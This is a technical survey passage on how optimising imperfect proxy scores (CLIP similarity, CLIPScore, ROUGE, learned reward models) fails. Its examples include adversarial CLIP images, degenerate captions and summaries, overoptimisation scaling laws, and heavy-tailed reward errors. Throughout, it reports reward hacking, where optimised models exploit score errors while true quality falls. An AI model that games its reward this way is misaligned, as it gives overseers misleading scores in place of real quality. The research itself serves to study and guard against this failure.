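The gradient search described earlier can produce an image with CLIP by using the cosine as its score. Early systems searched the inputs of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of numbers z into an image g(z) in a single pass. The search starts from a z that is either random or chosen so that g(z) resembles an existing image. At each step, it computes the embedding of g(z) and its cosine with the prompt's fixed embedding, then works backwards through CLIP and the generator to find how to change z.

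Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, described two ways in which raising the CLIP score could fail. To show the first, they changed the pixels of an ordinary photo directly, without a generator, adjusting each one slightly in whichever direction raised the score. The result looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

A score can rise this much because an image contains so many numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528. If changing each one slightly adds a millionth to the cosine, the changes together add 0.15, which is half the score of a well-matched pair. People don't notice because no single part of the image has changed much.

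The second case used the full search with a GAN. Liu and colleagues started from a z that produced a dog and used the prompt "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the image changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog. Turning a dog into a cat takes a long series of coordinated changes, and even with a generator, the search found small changes near the starting point that raised the score sooner.

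### Averaging over altered copies

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to score many randomly altered copies of each image and take the average. They shifted the copies, resized them, changed their colours and cut out patches. If a(y) is an altered copy of image y, the new score is

S_aug(x, y) = average, over random alterations a, of S(x, a(y)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctored dog image scores 0.35 for "cat" but averages only 0.18 across shifted or recoloured copies, while a real cat image scores 0.28 either way. Averaging then ranks the cat well above the dog, even though the dog scores higher on the unaltered image. To raise the average, a pattern of tiny changes would have to work on most of the altered copies at once, which is difficult because such patterns usually depend on exact pixel values. The real cat keeps its score because it is still recognisable after a small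 shift, and CLIP's training included random crops.

With the new score, the same search quickly turned the dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both searches, so it did not show that one of them had failed. Even with averaging, the search could still get stuck, so Liu and colleagues used best-of-n before the gradient search. They generated 10,000 random starting points, kept up to 15 of the best and searched among mixtures of those.

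VQGAN-CLIP, a tool public since April 2021, used the same kind of averaging with a generator called VQGAN, which builds images from a fixed set of learned visual elements. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *VQGAN-CLIP* as minimising the squared spherical distance between the prompt's embedding and the image's. This distance depends only on the angle between them, so it ranks images in the same order as the cosine. The tool ran for 400 steps, averaging over random crops with further changes such as flips, noise and colour shifts. Averaging alone often left patches of unwanted texture, so a penalty on large values of z was added to make the images more coherent.

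Raters gave VQGAN-CLIP's images an average of 4.6 out of 5 for how well they matched twelve prompts. The best of the three rival systems got 3.3, even though the researchers had picked the best of five images for each rival. However, the researchers also chose the prompts, compared VQGAN-CLIP with public versions of the rivals rather than the full ones, and told raters to put matching the prompt ahead of image quality. The result shows that maximising similarity can produce what a prompt asks for, but it is weaker evidence of whether people would like the images.

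### Retraining the encoder

Another approach is to change CLIP itself, so that tiny changes to an image have less effect on its embedding. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, alternate between two steps. They find the change to a training image that moves its embedding furthest from where the original CLIP put it, altering each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then adjust the image network to reduce that movement.

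Researchers tested a retrained version of CLIP on sets of three images, for which people had already judged which of two images looked more like the third. On one dataset, the original CLIP agreed with people 85.1% of the time, but its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers altered the third image to mislead it. The retrained version scored 91.1% on unaltered images and 71.8% on altered ones. On a second dataset, it again did better than the original on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell to 20.3% on altered ones, so retraining gives only partial protection.

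Retraining CLIP also changes what a search finds. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and searched for one with the same embedding as a given photo. The search produced noise when it used ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable picture with similar content to the photo when it used the retrained version.

Earlier, Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, had put a similar encoder into CLIPDraw, a program that makes drawings by adjusting curves. They then checked whether two other CLIP models could match each drawing to its prompt out of 100 possibilities:

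| Encoder used for drawing | Averaging over altered copies | Matched by first checker | Matched by second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 2% | 1% |
| Retrained | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Retrained | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Averaging helped more than retraining in this test. Once the program used averaging, retraining still brought a large benefit by the first checker's measure, but almost none by the second's.

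### Ranking outputs and finding the best one

People use similarity scores for two different jobs. The first is to rank ordinary outputs. For two typical outputs y and y′, we want

S(x, y) > S(x, y′) to mean, in most cases, that Q(x, y) > Q(x, y′).

The second requirement is that the score remain accurate at the optimum, so that if y* is the output with the highest score, Q(x, y*) is high as well. A score can be good for ranking and bad for optimisation, or the reverse. For example, a score that put the best output first and all the others in random order would be useless for ranking but perfect for optimisation.

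CLIP is good at judging how well a caption matches an image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used it for this in *CLIPScore*. Their score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption, with negative values set to zero. They multiplied it by 2.5 because the cosines they observed ran from roughly 0 to 0.4 and they wanted a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the score with about 17,000 expert ratings using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the percentage of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the percentage they put in opposite orders. CLIPScore reached 51.2, compared with 43.9 for CIDEr, an older measure that compares a caption with several written by people.

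Freiberger and colleagues took the titles of ten famous paintings and calculated the cosine similarity between each title and all ten paintings. The matching painting always scored highest. They then searched for a single image that would score highly for all ten titles, by repeatedly adjusting the image to raise its lowest score.

| Image | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A painting, with its own title | 0.27–0.33 |
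| A painting, with one of the other nine titles | 0.03–0.20 |
| Random noise, with any of the titles | 0.12–0.18 |
| The image found by changing pixels, with any of the titles | 0.54–0.55 |

The last image looks like nothing in particular, but a search engine using this CLIP model would rank it above the real painting for every title. Its cosine of 0.54 would give a CLIPScore of about 1.35, well above the top of the scale Hessel and colleagues intended.

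Checking the score against human ratings couldn't have revealed this problem. Suppose a score is badly wrong about one output in a billion. A check on 17,000 typical outputs would have a 0.002% chance of including one of these exceptions, and best-of-16 would almost never return one. But a gradient search moves towards high scores instead of drawing outputs at random, and the exceptions may have the highest scores.

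*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes a captioning model trained to maximise CLIPScore, a measure of how well a caption matches its image. Training raised the model's average CLIPScore from 0.758 to 0.860, but the captions became ungrammatical and repetitive. A caption for a picture of an airport ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". The model's score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2, although part of that drop came from correct details that the human captions did not mention.

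The researchers repaired the grammar by adding a second score, trained to distinguish human captions from scrambled ones. CLIPScore then rose only to 0.793. People preferred the repaired captions 49.0% of the time, and captions from the model before training on either score 41.8% of the time. Training on CLIPScore had therefore made some useful changes, but CLIPScore alone could not distinguish them from the nonsense.

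### Text scored against a reference

Similar problems appeared earlier in systems that produce only text. Researchers often score a translation or summary by its overlap with one a person wrote. BLEU, common in translation, counts short sequences of words that appear in both. ROUGE, common in summarisation, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

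*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared three ways to train a model to summarise news articles. The first trained the model to predict the words of human summaries, the second continued that training with ROUGE-L as a reward, and the third combined the two objectives. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it.

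| Training objective | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict human summaries | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-L got the lowest human ratings. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching words even when the sentences are broken, compared with 41.6 for the first model's summary of the same article. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) found a related pattern in summaries from a model trained on ROUGE-L, which often started sensibly and became meaningless as they went on.

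Word overlap can also be poor at ranking outputs, so these results do not show that ROUGE fails only under optimisation. On two image-caption datasets, *VCRScore* (2025) found rank correlations with human ratings of 0.17 and 0.22 for BLEU, compared with 0.51 and 0.65 for CLIPScore. The caption experiment separates ranking from optimisation more clearly, because CLIPScore had already proved good at ranking captions.

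If word overlap is the problem, a measure learned from human ratings should do better. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found that training on such a measure gave summaries with lower ROUGE scores but significantly higher human ratings than training on ROUGE. Learned measures still need testing on the outputs that optimisation selects. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) studied a method that draws 128 translations and uses a learned metric to choose the one most similar, on average, to the others. People rated the translations chosen by various metrics. The researchers used these ratings to compare the metrics, but warned that the chosen translations were a biased sample of the 128. They did not expect that switching to any other metric they considered would have significantly improved the translations.

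### What the generator contributes

The summariser that combined both objectives did well partly because it continued to learn from human sentences while it pursued ROUGE. A generator plays a similar role in image search by limiting the candidates to images it can produce. This can only lower the highest available score:

max over z of S(x, g(z)) ≤ max over all images y of S(x, y).

Restricting the search to images a generator can produce is worthwhile if most of the excluded images are high-scoring nonsense. Freiberger and colleagues repeated their search for one image that matches ten titles, this time varying the compact codes that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, decodes into pixels. The cosine similarities were 0.32 to 0.38, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 when they changed pixels directly. Part of the difference may come from the search method, which used no gradients. The new image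 still scored at least as high as the real paintings without depicting them, because Stable Diffusion's decoder can also turn codes that match no real image into pixels.

Ganz and Elad compared two ways of generating images with the same retrained encoder. On 100 captions, searching through VQGAN gave an average similarity of 34.3 (on a scale where a cosine of 1 is 100), while changing pixels directly gave about 36.8. In a larger test without a generator, their images had a higher CLIPScore than those of any rival with a reported score. The images did worse on the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photos. Their distance was 42.3, compared with 12.2 for GLIDE, a diffusion model. Ganz and Elad think this is because their method tends to produce colourful, artistic images, a style that the captions did not specify and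 the score did not penalise.

A generator may also be unable to produce what the user wants. Liu and colleagues used one trained on photos of 1,000 kinds of object. For "An elephant on top of a roof", it produced an unrecognisable roof and an elephant with no trunk. They got a better result by generating the foreground and background separately and optimising them to fit together.

A simpler restriction can replace the generator. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) build an image by adding together layers of different resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to a full 224 by 224 grid. The search changes all the layers at once. Changing one value in a coarse layer affects a large area of the image, so broad shapes can emerge as well as fine patterns. With random shifts and noise, this was enough to produce coherent pictures of volcanoes and city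 streets without a trained generator. They averaged over three CLIP models but found that one was sufficient.

An image can still score well by containing the words of the prompt, because CLIP learned to read text in images. Averaging over altered copies doesn't prevent this, because a written word usually remains legible after a small shift or change of colour. To discourage written words, Fort and Whitaker subtracted from each image's score a fraction of its similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

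### Similarity scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still search for high-similarity images, partly to study the models that score them. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses Fort and Whitaker's layered method for this purpose. According to the paper, an unrestricted search can find patterns that exploit quirks of one model and don't work on others.

CLIPScore is also still used for its original purpose, judging finished outputs. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it as one of its measures for evaluating descriptions of traffic scenes. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to each score and assesses the individual words in a caption, which makes a single score easier to interpret.

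A high similarity score is also weaker evidence of quality if the developers used CLIPScore or a closely related measure to select outputs or train the model, as some do when they apply reinforcement learning to image models. On CLIPScore alone, the captioning model that wrote "motion position area motionn" would rank above both the original model and the repaired version that people preferred.

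## How true quality changes as the score is pushed up

The captioning and summarisation experiments compared models before and after training on a score, so they do not show whether quality fell from the start or improved at first. The difference matters to anyone deciding how hard to optimise. Detecting it requires measuring quality at several strengths of optimisation.

### Five outputs and two scores

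Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. The base generator can produce only five outputs, and two proxy scores rate them differently:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

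Score A is nearly right for the three common outputs, but it is highest for d and e, which are rare and mediocre or worse. A check on ordinary outputs would find little wrong with it, because their average score is 0.30 and their average quality is 0.31.

To see what best-of-n returns under score A, add up the probabilities from the lowest score to the highest, which gives 0.5, 0.8, 0.96, 0.995 and 1. All n draws score no higher than c with probability 0.96ⁿ, and no higher than b with probability 0.8ⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns c with probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. For n = 4 this is 0.849 − 0.410, or about 0.44. The same subtraction gives 0.347 for b, 0.131 for d and 0.020 for e, so average quality is

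0.347 × 0.5 + 0.440 × 0.9 + 0.131 × 0.4 + 0.020 × 0.1 ≈ 0.62.

| n | Chance of c | Chance of d or e | Average of score A | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first few extra samples help because they replace the worthless output a with b or c. Later samples mostly replace c with d or e. Beyond about 90 samples, the user would do better with a single draw.

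Score B fails sooner because it is highest for output a, which makes up half of what the generator produces. Average quality drops from 0.31 to 0.18 with two samples and to 0.05 with four, while the average of score B rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

Wahi also applies score A through the penalised objective that developers use in training. As the penalty weakens, quality rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tried, so the rise and fall is not limited to selection.

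### Measuring the curve with a stand-in for people

A real language model has too many possible outputs to list, and asking people to judge enough of them is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. They took this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They used each smaller model as a proxy score for a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, then scored the results with the gold model.

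Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the base generator's average gold score is set to zero, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the harm catches up. Each method has its own values.

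Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new results matched the formula's predictions. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

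Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2β·d = 0, so d* = α/(2β), and the highest gold score is α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning,

α − β·log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the highest gold score is β·d*.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The curve returns to the base generator's level at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take around 200 billion samples. A developer with these values could waste a lot of computation on best-of-n but would never draw enough samples to lose all of its gains. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gradually, returning to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, but training can go that far in practice.

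### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but β fell, so true quality peaked later and at a higher level.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but training once on four times as many raised it substantially.

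The size of the generator made less difference than Gao and colleagues expected. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller generator's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The gold score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues did warn that their result might depend on the training settings.

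Their formula also estimates how much developers gain by collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with α and β unchanged, the final gold score is β·d·log k higher than a single round would give, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also concludes that retraining slows overoptimisation but each further round helps less.

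### What the stand-in can't settle

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the usual answer, so its scores were imperfect too. Gold scores averaged over many questions were much smoother than this fall and recovery.

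The experiment only measures how a proxy reward model's scores come to diverge from those of a larger "gold" model of the same family. If both models score long answers too highly, length counts as quality and the measured decline comes later than the real one. The gold model's scores could also be too high or too low for the unusual outputs that strong optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what those people want.

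Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the curves also don't show which method overoptimises more. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the scores but reached a higher gold score.

Some evidence comes from human judgements. OpenAI reported that best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the answers of WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web to answer questions. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward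 model used for training stopped carrying over to the other one. Both halves came from the same dataset, so this comparison would miss any bias they shared.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods raise the probability of the preferred output in each pair relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the base generator. These methods can still overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

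Direct alignment algorithms are also prone to over-optimisation, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested three of these algorithms on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the pull towards the base generator. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three algorithms, the share of comparisons the model won rose and then fell as KL divergence from the base generator increased. In runs with a weak pull, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after only a quarter of its first pass through the data.

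The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated less and, with one of the methods, hardly at all. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger *reward models* are harder to overoptimise, although it seems to conflict with their finding about generator size. In DPO the generator also acts as the reward model, because the score it implicitly gives an output is proportional to log(p/p₀), the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become.

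Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data do not favour either shape.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose there are three outputs and two comparisons, one preferring the first output to the second and the other the reverse. The training objective depends only on the relative probability of those two. It therefore has the same value whether each has a probability of one half or both are equally improbable and nearly all the probability goes to the third output, which nobody has judged.

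### Newer models and other kinds of score

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* provides one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Across 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score followed a + b·√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The score therefore grows slowly, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.83 to 3.55.

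The paper also derives a ceiling on the average gain. If the quality of outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1%, for example, 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats of optimisation, and going further cannot raise the ceiling. The formula says nothing about how far quality falls after that. Its support also comes from selecting and reweighting existing samples, not from training, and for the smallest proxy model log M fitted almost as well as its square root.

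A reward model can also be a language model that reads two outputs and picks the better one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train models to write stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold judge agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. Smaller judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But the models trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons.

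In one of these runs, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a writer of the same size. The writer's rating from the gold judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. By then, a writer trained by the original version of that judge, which had not learned from any story comparisons, had reached 542. A writer trained by a direct judge of the same size peaked at 961. Reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between the two peaks, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and a limited check with another gold judge was inconclusive. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not reliably predict how well it would work as a target.

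*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when the score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. When a model was trained on medical questions, its performance on a separate set of health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. Because the two numbers come from different questions, part of the gap may be due to the model failing to apply its skills to new material. The generators in both experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results do not show where quality would peak for the much larger systems of late 2026.

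### Four possible shapes

Rising and then falling is only one possibility. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out what determines the shape. They rank outputs by proxy score and give each a position u between 0 and 1, as in the earlier derivation of the KL formula. If q(u) is the average true quality at position u, the average quality of best-of-n is

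f(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight shifts towards the highest scores. The shape of f then depends on whether q is rising or falling at each end of the ranking:

| Shape of the curve | q among the lowest scores | q among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rising | Rising |
| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | Rising | Falling |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | Falling | Rising |
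| Steady decline | Falling | Falling |

In their example, q(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so quality rises up to the 92nd percentile of the proxy score and then falls to zero. The average quality of the output selected from n samples is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5. On a scale where the best output has quality 1, the average is 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

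True quality can decline from the first measurement of a training run onwards. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01 nats, so staying close to the base generator did not prevent the decline. After all 476 steps, accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

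Wahi's example shows why the table needs to be read with care. When score B ranks the five outputs, quality rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and then drops to 0 for the top output. Best-of-n hurts from the second sample, although according to the table it should first help and then hurt. The formula peaks at n of about 0.5, which is below the minimum of one sample.

We can measure how the curve starts with a simpler test. For random pairs of ordinary outputs, we subtract the quality of the lower-scoring output from that of the higher-scoring one. Picking the higher-scoring of two samples, instead of taking just one, changes average quality by exactly half the average difference. We can therefore check whether any selection is worthwhile without knowing the rest of the curve.

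Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true quality, but this is too strong. If output e in Wahi's example had a quality of 1 instead of 0.1, average quality under score A would climb to 0.72 at n = 10, fall to 0.60 at around n = 50 and then rise towards 1. The curve turns at most once if q itself does. Otherwise, a developer who sees quality start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

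### Finding the peak

If a developer can obtain trustworthy quality scores for a sample of outputs, they can estimate q and calculate the best n. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, looks for the point where the derivative of f is zero:

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

This method needs only the proxy and trusted scores of each sampled output, and a single round of calibration. In the altered example, though, the equation has a second solution near n = 50, where quality is at its lowest after the peak. Calculating f over the whole range of feasible n avoids mistaking this low point for the peak.

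The method can also tune a softer form of selection, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is the proxy score. This selection ignores the score when λ = 0 and becomes ordinary best-of-n when λ is very large. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single post and reversed the proxy score's ranking of the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with a tuned λ gave results about 10% better than best-of-n.

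The next experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. When true quality under best-of-n peaked and then declined as n increased, tuned soft selection kept it at the peak. When the proxy score disagreed with the larger model from the start, the best setting was λ = 0.

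## Which scoring errors make optimisation harmful

Optimising an imperfect score can improve true quality for as long as optimisation continues, or ruin quality after a few samples. The outcome depends more on how often very large scoring errors occur, and whether they occur on good or bad outputs, than on the usual size of the errors.

### Errors that only dilute the gain

We can always write the proxy score as S = Q + Z, where Z is the error. As Wahi pointed out, an error that is the same for every output does no harm. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves their order leaves its choice unchanged, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?*. Training with a KL penalty is more sensitive to errors, because the size of a score determines how much probability an output gains.

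Now suppose the error is random. Let Q and Z be independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. To find the average quality of outputs with a given score, we look for a constant k that makes the remainder Q − kS uncorrelated with S:

Cov(Q − kS, S) = Var(Q) − k · (Var(Q) + Var(Z)) = 0,

so k = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

Uncorrelated normal variables like these are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Outputs with score s therefore have average quality k·s. Gao and colleagues give the same formula for arbitrary means and show that it also holds approximately when the error is confined to a narrow range.

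If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then k is one half, and best-of-n gives these averages:

| n | Proxy score | True quality | True quality with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score overstates quality by a factor of two, and the noise removes about 30% of the available gain. Even so, more samples always improve quality.

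*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of error to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Multiplying every score by the same factor k would not change which output ranks first, but the correction matters when some scores are noisier than others. An output that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has an expected quality of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6, so the lower-scoring output is the better choice.

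Gao and colleagues found that gold scores rose and then fell, a pattern this model cannot produce. They concluded that their reward models' errors must either have a different distribution or arise in some other way.

### When very large errors are too common

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws, where this probability shrinks like 1/x³ for instance, have heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones.

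Keep quality normal with a standard deviation of 1, but let the error exceed z with probability 1/z³, for every z of at least 1. If we keep only outputs that score above a cut-off, we get:

| Cut-off | Share of outputs kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.004% | 0.10 |

Mild selection improves quality, but strict selection barely improves it at all. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand outputs, whereas a quality above even 5 occurs only once in about 3.5 million. Nearly every output that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error, and since error is independent of quality, those outputs are close to average in quality. If the errors were normal, a score of 10 would most likely come from 5 points of quality and 5 of error, which is about 70 billion times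 as probable as 0 points of quality and 10 of error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for this kind of selection, assuming quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to the base generator's level as the cut-off rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the user is no worse off than with a random output. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

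These results hold in the limit, which a real procedure may never approach. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, errors with very heavy tails made quality decline within 512 samples at every strength of correlation they tried. With a much milder heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually return to where it started.

### What heavy tails mean for training with a KL penalty

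Developers add a KL penalty partly to limit the damage from errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when scores have a heavy tail. In that case, for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some distribution of outputs has an average score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

Suppose scores above a million occur with probability 10⁻¹⁸, as in the power-law example. If the model is trained to produce such outputs once in 100,000 attempts and is otherwise unchanged, the average score rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more probable these outputs have become, and for a heavy-tailed score this logarithm grows more slowly than the score.

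True quality barely changes, because 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has a light tail, any gain in average quality shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Neither this result nor the one about scores requires quality and error to be independent. Kwa and colleagues also extend the argument to language models, where each action adds a token and the score depends only on the finished text.

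When quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalised objective can reach any level of average quality if the penalty is weak enough.

Although the bad policies exist, training will not necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary penalty on divergence, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, possibly along with quality. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence near a fixed target. Under a fixed limit, a model that already scores highly by exploiting errors can gain more by making those exploits more extreme than by improving its other answers. Capping the score would prevent this but would also distort tasks in which rare large rewards are real, such as trading shares.

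Best-of-n cannot take the same shortcut, because it makes an output at most n times as probable. Raising an output's probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 would take at least ten trillion samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a limit on the score that best-of-n can reach when tails are lighter than a power law, including some heavy ones. Best-of-n can still lead to the slower decline in the table above.

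To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings, and the best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average. The Llama model would almost never write that string. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and would raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

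This makes the low-KL shortcut unlikely for those two models. A light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed too, and a stronger search might have found higher scores. If reward models do have light-tailed errors, Gao and colleagues' curves should not have turned down. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they did because the independence assumption is wrong.

### When the error depends on quality

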